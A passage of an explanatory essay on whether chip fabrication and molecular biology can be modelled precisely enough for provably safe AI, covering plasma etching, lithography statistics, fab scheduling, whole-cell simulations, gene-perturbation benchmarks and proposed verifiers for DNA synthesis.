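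Proofs usually cover only parts of a chip. For the whole chip, companies still rely on simulations with random and hand-picked inputs. In 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, listed processor verification and industrial process control among the programme's possible applications, but not chip fabrication.

A proof that a chip design divides correctly guarantees that a manufactured chip will do so only if the factory also made what the design describes. *A realistic view of formal verification* (Mahony, 2022), a post to a system safety mailing list, calls the relationship between assured designs and manufactured objects a possibly subtler threat to verification. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) gives an example from Google, where a few processor cores in every several thousand machines occasionally computed wrong answers without any warning,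 although other cores of the same design worked correctly.

### From gas to wafer

Plasma etching carves a circuit's pattern into a wafer, a silicon disc about the size of a large dinner plate. About 40 to 45 percent of the steps in making a chip use a plasma, according to *Science Challenges and Research Opportunities for Plasma Applications in Microelectronics*, by Graves, Labelle and colleagues.

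To etch silicon dioxide, a machine feeds a gas of carbon and fluorine compounds into a chamber at perhaps a fifty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. A rapidly alternating electric field accelerates free electrons, which hit the gas molecules and break them into fragments, including charged ions and neutral but reactive radicals. A strong electric field in a thin layer just above the wafer pulls the ions straight down. The radicals arrive from all directions and coat the surface, and the ions' impacts supply the energy for fluorine to react with the silicon and carry it away as gas. Few ions hit the side walls of a growing hole, and a film protects the walls, so the hole gets deeper without getting much wider.

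*Future of plasma etching for microelectronics* (Oehrlein, Brandstadter and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that etches holes 100 nanometres wide and 10 micrometres deep through 400 layers, each about 25 nanometres thick. If a model's etch rate is wrong by 10 percent, its predicted depth is off by a micrometre, or 40 layers.

The first difficulty in predicting the rate is missing data. For each way that an electron can break up a molecule, the number of reactions per second in a given volume is

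*n*ₑ × *n* × (average of σ*v*),

where *n*ₑ and *n* are the densities of electrons and molecules, *v* is the electron's speed, and σ is the cross-section, the effective size of the target that the molecule presents. The cross-section depends on the electron's energy and has to come from an experiment or a quantum calculation. Graves and colleagues report that the break-up of molecules into neutral fragments is among the most important of these processes and among the least studied. Theorists can calculate fairly well how an electron excites a molecule, but they generally lack tools to predict which fragments the excited molecule then turns into. Meanwhile, the industry keeps introducing new gases.

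The surface is no easier to model. When a fluorocarbon plasma etches silicon dioxide, a mixed layer less than 2 nanometres thick forms on top of the oxide. Oehrlein and colleagues describe experiments in which etching continued even when a fluorocarbon film was too thick for ions to get through. The ions apparently knocked fluorine out of the film and into the oxide below. Adding oxygen thinned the film and sped up the etching, until ions could hit the mixed layer directly and the rate levelled off. A model fitted to etching under the thick film would therefore be wrong once ions reached the mixed layer. Researchers still don't fully understand how the reacting substances move through the layer.

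Modellers often fill these gaps by adjusting parameters until the model matches measurements. With enough parameters they can usually get a match, but Graves and colleagues warn that such models have limited ability to extrapolate beyond the conditions they were fitted to. This is a serious weakness if an AI is going to propose new recipes.

### Too many atoms, too many picoseconds

In principle, a modeller could avoid fitted parameters by simulating the atoms. Most such simulations of etching follow a few thousand atoms for a few picoseconds, according to Oehrlein and colleagues, whereas an etching cycle can last tens of seconds. A simulation of a full cycle would have to run about ten trillion times longer, and etching a single hole of the size above removes about five billion atoms.

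Modellers therefore use a chain of models. Quantum calculations give the forces between atoms, atomic simulations estimate what happens when an ion hits the surface, a statistical model uses those estimates to predict the shape of a hole, and a fluid-like model describes the whole chamber. Each model needs a closure for whatever the smaller-scale model leaves out. A verifier would also need a limit on how much error passes from each model to the next. Oehrlein and colleagues list control of this error among the field's unmet needs.

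Machine learning has made some of the links much faster. One approach trains a neural network on quantum calculations so that it can predict the forces between atoms with a fraction of the computation. *A Lightweight Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potential via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) tests such networks on the etching of silicon dioxide. An existing general-purpose network, 7net-0, had fairly small average errors along simulated etching trajectories, but its accuracy fell markedly at the impact energies of real etching, which reach hundreds of electron volts. These collisions push atoms much closer together than they get in the near-equilibrium crystals that dominate most training data. The tests also measured error against density functional theory, which is itself an approximation, so even a perfect score would not show how closely the network matches reality.

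*AI4Plasma II* (2026) presents a fast substitute for chamber-scale simulations of a standard research reactor with a variable electrode gap. It can let engineers try many more designs, but it also reproduces any errors in the simulator it imitates. It belongs at level 1 of the six levels of world model because it is a trained black box.

### A chamber that remembers

Even a perfect model of the gas and the wafer would also need to include the chamber's history, because material from each wafer settles on the walls and some of it later comes off. Suppose pumps remove 10 percent of the radicals per millisecond, reactions at a clean wall remove another 10 percent, and nothing else removes any. If a film builds up and halves the loss at the wall, the total loss falls from 20 percent to 15 percent. With the same gas and power, the density of radicals then rises by a third, and the next wafer may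 etch differently.

Graves and colleagues call for sensors that can monitor chamber walls during operation. Other important quantities are hard to observe too. At very low temperatures, the recorded temperature is usually the set temperature of the plate under the wafer, and the wafer's surface may be considerably hotter. The usual settings (pressure, gas flow and power) also depend on the equipment, so a recipe that works in one machine may not work in another.

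Factories cope with drift through feedback. They clean and recoat the chambers, measure finished wafers, and adjust the recipe for the next batch. During etching, an instrument monitors the colour of the plasma's light, which changes when the plasma breaks through to a new material. The machine can then stop at the right layer even if nobody predicted the etch rate. This controls depth well, but engineers usually learn the shape of the holes only afterwards, under an electron microscope.

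How much plasma chemistry a verifier has to model depends on the specification. A simple interlock can guarantee that a toxic gas never flows while the exhaust is off, and proving this requires no plasma chemistry. Protecting people from an etching machine is therefore far easier than proving that its wafers will work, which requires modelling nearly all of the chemistry.

### Engineers against algorithms

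Keren Kanarik and colleagues, mostly at the equipment maker Lam Research, measured how people find a recipe without a reliable model. For *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), they built a game around a simulated etching machine. Players chose settings such as pressure, power and gas flows, saw the resulting hole, and tried again until it met a detailed specification. Each recipe cost an imaginary $1,000, and each batch added another $1,000.

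The best player, a senior engineer, met the specification for $105,000. Kanarik and colleagues then tried three algorithms that fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to choose the next recipe. The algorithms started with no information about etching, and only 13 of their 300 runs beat the engineer. They did much better when the engineer made the early progress and then handed over to them, with limits on the settings they could try. The best algorithm then finished for a median total of $52,000, about half of what the engineer had spent alone.

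That contest between people and machines is now dated, because its algorithms started with no prior knowledge, whereas current AI models have learned from a large published literature on etching. Oehrlein and colleagues hope that AI, together with better databases of how plasma particles behave, will replace trial and error with science-based development. But even an AI that found good recipes at a tenth of the cost wouldn't have proved them correct, because success in trials doesn't guarantee that a recipe will work on every wafer it is later used on.

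### Twenty photons per square nanometre

Before etching, lithography prints the pattern by shining light onto a light-sensitive coating called a resist. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Each photon carries about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, far more than a photon of visible light, so a given dose of energy contains far fewer photons. A dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre puts only about 20 photons on each square nanometre.

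Photons arrive at random. If the average number is *n*, the standard deviation is √*n*, so an average of 20 comes with a spread of about 4.5, or 22 percent. Larger areas receive more photons, so their relative spread is smaller. About 6,400 photons land on a contact (a vertical connection between a transistor and the wiring) that is 20 nanometres across. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, it absorbs roughly 1,280, with a spread of 2.8 percent. But a chip has many contacts, and among 100 billion of them, the one that absorbs the least light is expected to absorb about 18 percent less than average, which may be too little to open the hole.

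If each of *N* contacts fails independently with probability *p*, the share of chips without a failed contact is

(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*Np*).

For 90 percent of chips with 10 billion contacts to have no bad ones, the probability *p* that a contact fails must be about 1 in 100 billion. Showing this with the usual 95 percent confidence requires testing about 300 billion contacts without a failure. A microscope that inspected a million contacts a minute would need about seven months. Thirty finished chips in a row with no bad contacts could provide the same evidence, but a chip takes months to finish, and engineers can't always tell what caused an electrical fault. They would also have to repeat the tests for a new resist or a smaller contact.

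Better starting data can't remove this kind of uncertainty, because quantum mechanics makes the arrival of photons random. A nondeterministic model isn't useful either. Any contact might receive too few photons, so a proof covering every case would have to allow for a chip on which every contact failed. The model therefore needs probabilities, and physicists know those for photon arrival extremely well. The model is weaker for what happens next, when each absorbed photon knocks electrons loose and these set off reactions among unevenly scattered molecules in the resist. Failures may also cluster, for example where the wafer is slightly out of focus, and then they can't be treated as independent.

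Manufacturers can reduce the randomness by using more light. Doubling the dose cuts the relative spread by a factor of √2, but each exposure takes about twice as long on a very expensive machine. Manufacturers can also add spare memory cells. Discarding the chips that fail lets them sell reliable ones, even though they cannot guarantee in advance that any particular chip will work.

### Wafers that come back

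A factory also has dynamics of its own, because each wafer returns to the same machines many times as it gains layers. In 1991 Steve Lu and P. R. Kumar published an example in which these return visits cause a backlog that grows without limit, even though every machine has spare capacity.

Suppose a batch of wafers arrives every hour and goes through four steps. Machine A does steps 1 and 4, and machine B does steps 2 and 3. Steps 1 and 3 take one minute each, and steps 2 and 4 take 40 minutes each. Each machine therefore has 41 minutes of work per hour. Suppose also that A always gives step 4 priority over step 1, and B always gives step 2 priority over step 3, interrupting other work if necessary.

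While A has batches waiting for step 4, it does no step 1, so nothing new reaches step 2. While B has batches waiting for step 2, it does no step 3, so nothing new reaches step 4. So if the factory starts empty, the two long steps, 2 and 4, never run at the same time (leaving aside exact ties). Together they need 80 minutes per batch, but a new batch arrives every 60. The factory receives 24 batches a day and can finish at most 18, so the backlog grows by at least six a day.

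Checking only whether each machine has enough capacity would miss this. Jim Dai and Gideon Weiss proved in 1996 that, in a standard model of such factories, the backlog stays bounded if every machine always serves the batch closest to completion and no machine has more work than it can do. For priority rules in general, David Gamarnik and Dmitriy Katz showed in 2009 that no algorithm can always decide whether the backlog will stay bounded. A factory manager can avoid the undecidable cases by choosing a rule already proved to keep the backlog bounded.

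The theorem's model leaves out machine breakdowns, furnaces that process several batches at once, and wafers that spoil if they wait too long between steps. Scheduling is still the most promising part of fabrication to model formally, because the factory's computers record where every wafer is and people can choose the scheduling rules.

### A circuit outside the digital description

Designers can also verify chip logic because they are free to choose its rules, and an experiment from the 1990s shows what can happen without such rules. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. He used a reconfigurable chip, whose logic cells users can connect in different ways, and described the result in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996).

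Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design the circuit. It started with 50 random configurations of a 10-by-10 block of cells, tested each one on the real chip, and bred the next generation from the best, with random changes. He gave the circuit no clock and did not require its signals to settle into clean 0s and 1s. After several thousand generations, the algorithm had found a circuit that did the job with very few cells.

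Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed their values. They must have influenced the rest of the circuit through some physical effect, perhaps the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip. Its digital description was identical in both places, so that description was not a sound model of the circuit in either.

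The algorithm selected only for performance on real silicon, so it kept designs that used physical effects outside the digital description. Design rules make silicon behave digitally only in circuits that follow them, and a strong optimiser with access to the hardware won't necessarily follow them unless something enforces them.

Ordinary design software enforces these conditions by requiring a clock, flagging loops of gates that have no storage element, and checking that every signal settles in time. A gatekeeper with the same checks would have rejected Thompson's circuit without an explanation of how it worked, which shows the value of designing systems to be verifiable.

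It still relies on the rules being strict enough, and engineers wrote them to prevent honest mistakes, not deliberate attacks. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can corrupt ordinary memory chips just by reading the same rows repeatedly, which disturbs the charge stored in neighbouring rows. They caused errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The chips had passed their manufacturers' checks, and the program used only permitted operations. Attackers have since used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to break into computers. Some advocates of provable safety want to add the memory's electrical physics to the formal model, so that software can avoid every dangerous pattern of access. Such a model would be hard to build, but engineers can at least measure a finished memory chip as often as they like. They can't yet do that with the wall of a plasma chamber or the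 bottom of a hole while it is forming.

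## How much of molecular biology can be modelled from chemistry?

Living cells run on ordinary chemistry in warm, salty water, without the high-energy ions that make plasma etching so hard to simulate. Physicists have no serious doubts about the forces involved. But the events that matter in a cell last anywhere from a trillionth of a second to a lifetime, and no design rules keep processes at one level from interfering with those at another. Biologists can now simulate the whole life of a very simple bacterium by leaving out individual atoms and using measurements for most of the properties that the atoms would have determined.

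### One femtosecond at a time

The most direct way to model a molecule is molecular dynamics. A computer calculates the force on every atom, uses Newton's laws to move the atoms forward by a tiny time step, and repeats. The step must be much shorter than the period of the fastest vibration. A hydrogen atom in a water molecule vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so steps last one or a few femtoseconds, and simulating one second takes roughly 10¹⁵ of them. The atoms can be divided among many processors, but the steps must still run in order because each starts from the result of the last.

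*Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) describes a supercomputer built only for molecular dynamics, which simulates 100 microseconds of a million atoms' motion per day. At that rate, simulating one second would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA researchers break the molecular-dynamics timescale barrier with world’s largest chip* reports a newer simulation that reached 300 microseconds per day for 800,000 atoms of tantalum, a heavy metal. Tantalum is easier to simulate than water and proteins because it permits longer time steps and involves only short-range forces. Water and proteins exert electrical forces over long distances, so the processors have to exchange far more data.

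Larger systems run much more slowly. *Characterizing Machine Learning Force Fields as Emerging Molecular Dynamics Workloads* (2026) gives recent speeds for systems of up to 204 million atoms. These simulations generally treat chemical bonds as springs that can't break, so they can't show chemical reactions. Simulating a reaction requires forces nearly as accurate as those from a quantum calculation. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day*, got such forces from a neural network running on 12,000 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Their simulation ran about 30 times faster than before, covering one microsecond of simulated time per week.

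| Simulation | Simulated per day | Computing time for one second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million atoms, Anton 3 | 100 microseconds | 27 years |
| 82,000 atoms | 687 nanoseconds | 4,000 years |
| 53 million atoms | 116 nanoseconds | 24,000 years |
| 204 million atoms | 35 nanoseconds | 78,000 years |
| Near-quantum accuracy, Fugaku | 149 nanoseconds | 18,000 years |

Many proteins take longer than a millisecond to fold. According to *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (2026), direct simulations of folding reach microseconds or, in exceptional cases, milliseconds for small, fast-folding proteins.

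One shortcut is a Markov state model, which combines many short simulations. It sorts the protein's shapes into groups, counts how often the protein moves from one group to another, and calculates the slow behaviour from those counts. This works well if the short simulations visited every important shape, but the model omits any shape they missed, so a verifier can't treat it as a complete list of what the protein can do. Another shortcut is to use machine learning to take longer time steps. *Transferable Generative Models Bridge Femtosecond to Nanosecond Time-Step Molecular Dynamics* (2025) presents models that advance a molecule by a nanosecond at a time, so simulating a second would take a billion steps. A proof would still require a limit on the error of each step.

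### Counting molecules instead of atoms

A model of a whole cell doesn't need to know where each atom is. It can keep count of the molecules of each kind and give every reaction a rate, which then serves as a closure for all the atomic motion. In principle chemists can calculate the rate from the height of the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross:

*k* = *A* × e^(−*E*/*RT*).

Here *k* is the rate constant, *E* is the energy barrier, and *A* is roughly how often the molecules would cross if there were no barrier. *R* is the gas constant and *T* the temperature, and at body temperature *RT* is about 0.62 kilocalories per mole. Quantum chemists consider an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole excellent and call it chemical accuracy. Because the barrier is in the exponent, an error of that size makes the rate wrong by a factor of five, and an error of 3 kilocalories per mole makes it wrong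 by a factor of about 130.

Modellers usually take reaction rates from experiments, often on a purified enzyme from another species. Errors in thousands of these measurements can carry over into a cell model.

### A bacterium from birth to division

Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published the first model of a whole cell in 2012. It covered *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with about 500 genes, and combined 28 smaller models of processes such as copying DNA and building proteins. For each second of simulated time, the smaller models ran separately and then exchanged results. The model's predictions of which genes the bacterium can't live without agreed with experiments for 79 percent of genes. It left out almost all of the cell's geometry.

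The later work uses an even simpler organism. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute removed genes from a related bacterium until the cell had few beyond those it needs to grow in a rich broth. A version called JCVI-syn3A has 493 genes and is about 400 nanometres across.

Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, modelled a minimal cell with more than 7,200 reactions among 7,765 kinds of molecule and intermediate. They used ordinary differential equations for its metabolism. For processes that involve only a few copies of a molecule, such as reading a gene, they drew each reaction at random according to its rate. In the three-dimensional version, large molecules also had to drift into each other before they could react. This took a lot of computation, so they ran it for only eight cells and the first 20 minutes,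 before much growth takes place. A version that needed less computation, because it assumed the cell's contents were evenly mixed, covered the full cycle for 207 cells. In 33 of those, a fuel molecule ran out and energy production stopped.

The model's builders took the starting positions of the 503 ribosomes, the machines that build proteins, from electron microscope images of a real cell. They scaled most of the starting concentrations of small molecules from measurements of *E. coli*, a much larger bacterium, because nobody had absolute figures for JCVI-syn3A. Even so, the model produced believable values for quantities they hadn't set in advance. For example, its average lifetime for messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene, was reasonably close to the two minutes measured in a related bacterium.

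The 2024 critic of guaranteed-safe AI cited this simulation as the state of the art, describing it as a 2-billion-atom cell. *NVIDIA GPUs Enable Simulation of a Living Cell* (Salian) also uses that phrase, but the model does not represent individual atoms. Two billion is roughly the number of atoms in the real cell. Simulating 20 minutes of its life atom by atom would take 33,000 years, even at the speed Anton 3 reaches with only a million atoms. The critic therefore overstated how close anyone had come to simulating a cell from physics. The correction also weakens the critic's argument, because it shows how much biologists can predict without such a simulation.

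The group simulated the complete cell cycle in three dimensions in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026), adding a growing membrane, a chromosome that copies itself and separates, and division into two daughters. Each simulated cell is different because molecules meet by chance, and the model predicts how unevenly the daughters share them. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that simulating one 105-minute cycle takes six days on two graphics processors, and that the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one in length.

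That is impressive, but the two minutes are weaker evidence than they seem, because Thornburg and colleagues used images of real cells to constrain how the simulated ones grow and repeatedly refined the model against experiments. A harder test would be to predict what happens when the cell is changed in a way the modellers hadn't seen.

Other details that modellers once put in by hand are starting to get physical explanations. Earlier models fixed the ribosomes at the positions seen under the microscope. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* traces their spread-out arrangement to the electric charge on the cell's proteins.

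A verifier would also want to know about rare events. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* uses the average of 50 simulated cells from the 2026 model. If none of the 50 cells does something dangerous, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the chance is below about 6 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million would require about three million runs without a dangerous event, which would take one pair of graphics processors 49,000 years. The result would still describe only the model, whose rates may be inaccurate.

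Some researchers are trying to put the molecules' physical detail back in. Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, assembled a model of JCVI-syn3A from 561 million beads, most of which stand for several atoms each. Together with the surrounding water, the model represents more than six billion atoms. Despite the paper's title, they couldn't yet run the simulation, because the standard software struggled with so many particles. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, from February 2026, builds a more manageable version, half as wide and with about an eighth of the volume.

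### Genes without a known job

More computing would speed all of this up, but it can't supply reactions that nobody has discovered. When the Venter Institute announced the first version of its minimal cell in 2016, it couldn't say exactly what 149 of the 473 genes did, although removing almost any one of them killed the cell or made it grow poorly. Biologists had a general idea of what 84 of the 149 did, for example that a gene made some sort of enzyme, but no idea what the other 65 did.

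The number of genes with unknown functions has since fallen. The J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) later counted 92 out of 493 in the version that Thornburg and colleagues modelled. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) puts the unknown share at about 15 percent of the original minimal cell's 438 proteins. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because researchers disagree on whether a vague label counts as knowing what a gene does.

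Mushegian and colleagues then studied 56 proteins that still had no useful description. They compared each protein's sequence, and the shape that the program AlphaFold predicts for it, with those of proteins whose functions are known. This suggested a function for about a quarter of the 56. One essential protein crosses the cell membrane twelve times and resembles both proteins that carry sugars and proteins that carry the building blocks of DNA. Mushegian and colleagues think it could carry either. This is progress for biologists, who now know what to test, but a modeller needs to know which molecule the protein carries and how fast.

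Some reactions that the cell needs to survive also have no known gene to account for them. Thornburg and colleagues included several in their 2022 model by assuming that proteins of unknown function carry them out. This assumption is probably right in most cases, and it lets the simulated cell live. But a cautious verifier would have to allow an unknown protein to do anything that a protein of its size and location could do, and could then conclude almost nothing useful about the inside of the cell. Leaving the protein out would also be a mistake, because the model would then give definite answers about a cell that could not survive.

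These gaps are in the simplest cell anyone has grown. Thornburg and colleagues list 38 percent of *E. coli*'s genes as having an unclear function, although it is the most studied bacterium. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and biologists have barely studied many of them. In *Functional unknomics* (2023), João Rocha, Sean Munro, Matthew Freeman and colleagues suppressed 260 poorly understood genes that fruit flies share with humans. About a quarter were necessary for the flies to survive, so a modeller can't assume that a gene is safe to ignore because it is poorly understood.

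### Predicting an effect without the mechanism

A model might be able to learn what genes do from data, without anyone working out how they do it. Several groups have trained large neural networks, called foundation models, on gene activity in millions of individual cells, hoping to predict what happens when an experimenter switches a gene on or off.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep learning models, five of them foundation models. In one experiment, researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together in human leukaemia cells. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half.

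Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared them with a rule that does almost nothing. It takes the effect of each gene alone and adds the two on a logarithmic scale:

prediction = (activity with A) + (activity with B) − (normal activity).

One rule predicts the effect of turning up two genes together by multiplying their separate effects, without using any data on pairs. If turning up gene A doubles the output of a third gene, and turning up gene B triples it, the rule predicts that turning up both will multiply it by six. Every deep learning model tested had a substantially larger error than this rule.

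The additive rule may do well only because most genes don't interact. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found a surprising combined effect in about 4 percent of the cases they examined, and the rule misses all of these by design. But none of the neural networks were better at identifying them than a baseline that predicts no change from normal activity. For single genes they hadn't seen in training, none consistently beat a prediction of the average effect of the genes in the training data.

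Data from the same kind of experiment in another cell type did help, and a simple linear model trained on it was the best predictor. This suggests that gene effects are partly predictable, and that observing undisturbed cells is a poor way to learn about them. Zou raised the same difficulty about world models in general.

Later studies have so far mostly supported the result of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, who used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, beat the leading deep learning models with a different simple baseline. *Systema* covered ten datasets and found that plain averages did about as well as three established methods. Averages can score well because cells tend to change in similar ways whichever gene an experimenter disturbs. In July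 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported a similar result for a related task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition on this problem. Teams trained models on the effects of silencing some genes in human stem cells, then predicted the effects of silencing others. The score combined three measures of improvement over an average-based baseline, and counted anything worse than the baseline as zero. Entrants found that exaggerating the predicted changes could raise their score while making the predicted activity levels less accurate. A flaw of this kind would be a serious problem in a specification given to a strong optimiser.

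Newer models may be doing better. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a model trained on many kinds of perturbation experiment together, which fits the lesson about data, and reports an advantage over earlier methods. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites several recent benchmarks in which foundation models win on some measures, and describes the question as open. A model that correctly ranks the ten most promising genes may be enough for a drug company, but a proof needs a limit on the error for every gene and gene pair, including the pairs with surprising effects. None of these benchmarks is designed to establish such a limit.

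Predicting protein structure is machine learning's great success in biology, so it's a fairer place to test whether a network has learned the underlying physics. In a study published in 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested programs that predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together, including AlphaFold 3. They altered the protein so that the molecule should no longer bind, either by removing the chemical groups that hold it in place or by filling the binding pocket with bulky ones. The programs often put the molecule in the same place anyway. They had apparently learned where that molecule usually sits in proteins of that family, which works very well for natural proteins but poorly for one designed to be different.

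Boltz-2, released in 2025, predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein as well as the structure the two form. In its developers' tests, it came close to the accuracy of slow physical simulations with about a thousandth of the computation. Its errors are still around one kilocalorie per mole. Because the binding constant depends exponentially on energy, an error of that size makes the predicted constant wrong by a factor of about five at room temperature.

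### If every reaction were known

If biologists identified every reaction in a cell, a verifier could represent the cell as a Petri net, a standard model in computer science. Each kind of molecule has a container that holds one token per molecule. The reaction A + B → C removes one token from A and one from B, and adds one to C. The verifier would then try to determine whether some sequence of reactions leads from the present counts of each molecule to a given set of counts.

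Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that an algorithm can always decide whether a reaction network could get from one set of molecule counts to another. In 2021 Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski, and independently Jérôme Leroux, proved a lower limit on the time this takes in the worst case. Together with an earlier upper limit by Leroux and Sylvain Schmitz, their results make the problem Ackermann-complete. This means that the time needed for the hardest networks grows with network size at a rate comparable to the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. The function's value is 4 at (1, 2), 7 at (2, 2) and 29 at (3, 2), and at (4, 2) it has 19,729 digits.

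This theorem is less relevant than it looks to whether biology can be formally analysed, though people who think it can't be often cite it. The theorem concerns reaching an exact set of molecule counts, whereas a safety specification usually concerns whether a poison can reach at least some level. That problem is easier, though the memory needed to solve it can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. The theorem also lets the counts grow without limit, but a real cell has a limited supply of atoms, so its number of possible states is finite. That number is still very large. The 2022 model has 7,765 kinds of molecule, compared with seven variables in the enzyme model on which verification tools competed in 2026. If each kind were merely present or absent, there would be about 10²³³⁷ combinations.

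More seriously, the Petri net ignores rates, so it allows reactions in any order, however unlikely. In one permitted history, the cell breaks down every piece of messenger RNA before a ribosome can translate it, and dies. Because the model permits this history, it can't be used to prove that the cell survives, even though it is sound.

Adding the rates gives the chemical master equation, which tracks the probability *P*(*s*) of every state *s*:

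d*P*(*s*)/d*t* = (probability flowing into *s* from other states) − (probability flowing out of *s*).

There is one such equation for each state, and a cell has too many states for anyone to write down all the equations, let alone solve them. Thornburg and colleagues instead sampled random histories that follow the same probabilities, which is a good way to learn what usually happens.

Sometimes the structure of a network allows a proof without any of this. Take an enzyme E that binds a molecule S and turns it into a product P:

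E + S ⇌ ES → E + P.

The reactions don't change the total number of enzyme molecules, free and bound. If the cell has 100 enzyme molecules and each makes at most 10 product molecules per second on average while bound, the cell makes at most 1,000 per second on average, however much S it takes in. The modeller can calculate this limit without knowing how fast S binds.

A deeper result of this kind is the deficiency zero theorem, which Fritz Horn, Roy Jackson and Martin Feinberg developed in the 1970s. It applies to networks in which every reaction can be undone, either directly or through a series of other reactions. A network's deficiency is the number of distinct combinations of molecules that appear on either side of an arrow, minus the number of separate connected groups they form, minus the number of independent reactions. For E + S ⇌ ES, that gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. When the deficiency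 is zero, the usual rate equations have exactly one steady state for each set of conserved totals, and small disturbances die away. This holds for any rate constants, so a modeller can rely on it without measuring them.

The theorem doesn't cover most of the chemistry in a living cell. It doesn't apply to the enzyme above, because the enzyme's last step goes only one way. Cells also depend on switches with two stable states, which the theorem rules out in any network it covers. Engineers designing new reaction networks could choose ones that the theorem covers, much as chip designers choose circuits with a clock.

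### Could a proof rule out infection?

One dispute about biology and guaranteed-safe AI concerns machines that make DNA to order. The 2024 critic maintained that proving a given virus harmless would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2025 a defender of the approach replied that proving safety doesn't require such a precise simulation. A virus has to enter a cell to infect someone, so the verifier could model every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, each within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can bring about entry, the virus can't infect humans, and the verifier doesn't need to model the rest of the body.

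Every virus that can infect a human can enter a human cell, so forbidding all viruses that can enter one is a sound overapproximation, though it also excludes many that can't infect a human. The problem becomes predicting whether a virus can get through a cell membrane rather than what it does in the body. The critic, however, asked a broader question, about harm of any kind.

The argument assumes that the pairs in the model cover every route of entry. Logic can't establish this biological premise, and how much confidence it deserves depends on how completely biologists understand the process. The argument also needs a reliable answer for each pair, and the timescales affect whether we can get one.

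The patch holds about 160 million atoms, counting the membrane and the water around it to a depth of 50 nanometres. At the speed given earlier for 204 million atoms, simulating one millisecond would take 78 years. A virus with 20 proteins and a cell with 3,000 kinds of surface protein make 60,000 pairs, so simulating each pair for a millisecond would take nearly five million years of machine time. Even if nothing happens in the simulated millisecond, something could still happen in the next one. The defender acknowledged that the scheme is beyond current capabilities.

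A version that needs less computation would predict how strongly each pair binds and flag any pair above some threshold. Binding strength depends exponentially on energy, as reaction rates do, so if the predictions can be off by 3 kilocalories per mole, the verifier has to set its threshold about 130 times lower than the dangerous level to catch every dangerous pair. It then also flags many harmless pairs.

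With 60,000 pairs to check, even rare false alarms can make the verifier reject most harmless viruses. If it wrongly flags one harmless pair in 10,000, independently of the others, a harmless virus passes with probability (1 − 0.0001)^60,000, or about 0.25 percent, so the guarantee would cover almost no harmless viruses. With an error rate of one pair in a million, about 94 percent would pass. The proposal could still work in principle, but its usefulness depends on a level of accuracy for protein pairs that nobody has demonstrated.

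Even if it were applied with perfect accuracy, a rule against sequences whose products enter human cells would block some useful treatments. Gene therapies, for example, often use a modified virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, so the rule would forbid them. The rule's defender accepted this. Judging by binding alone would also flag many ordinary medicines, including insulin, which works by attaching to a protein on the cell surface. The defender replied that a flag would start a further process, in which a sequence becomes permissible once there is an antibody that neutralises its product. That might rescue many useful sequences, but whether each antibody works in a patient would again depend on how the body behaves.

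### A list of approved sequences

Other advocates of provable safety leave the biology out of the proof. In their design, a biosafety board keeps a list of approved DNA sequences, and a gatekeeper lets the synthesis machine make only those. The gatekeeper compares the letters of a requested sequence with those of listed sequences, and it needs about 30 such comparisons to search a sorted list of a billion entries. The proof concerns the software and hardware that perform this search, so it uses methods that already work for processors.

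The proof guarantees only that the machine makes nothing the board hasn't approved. The board must still judge what is harmless. The 2024 critic's doubts about hardware still apply, since someone has to check that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, but inspecting a machine is much easier than modelling a human body.

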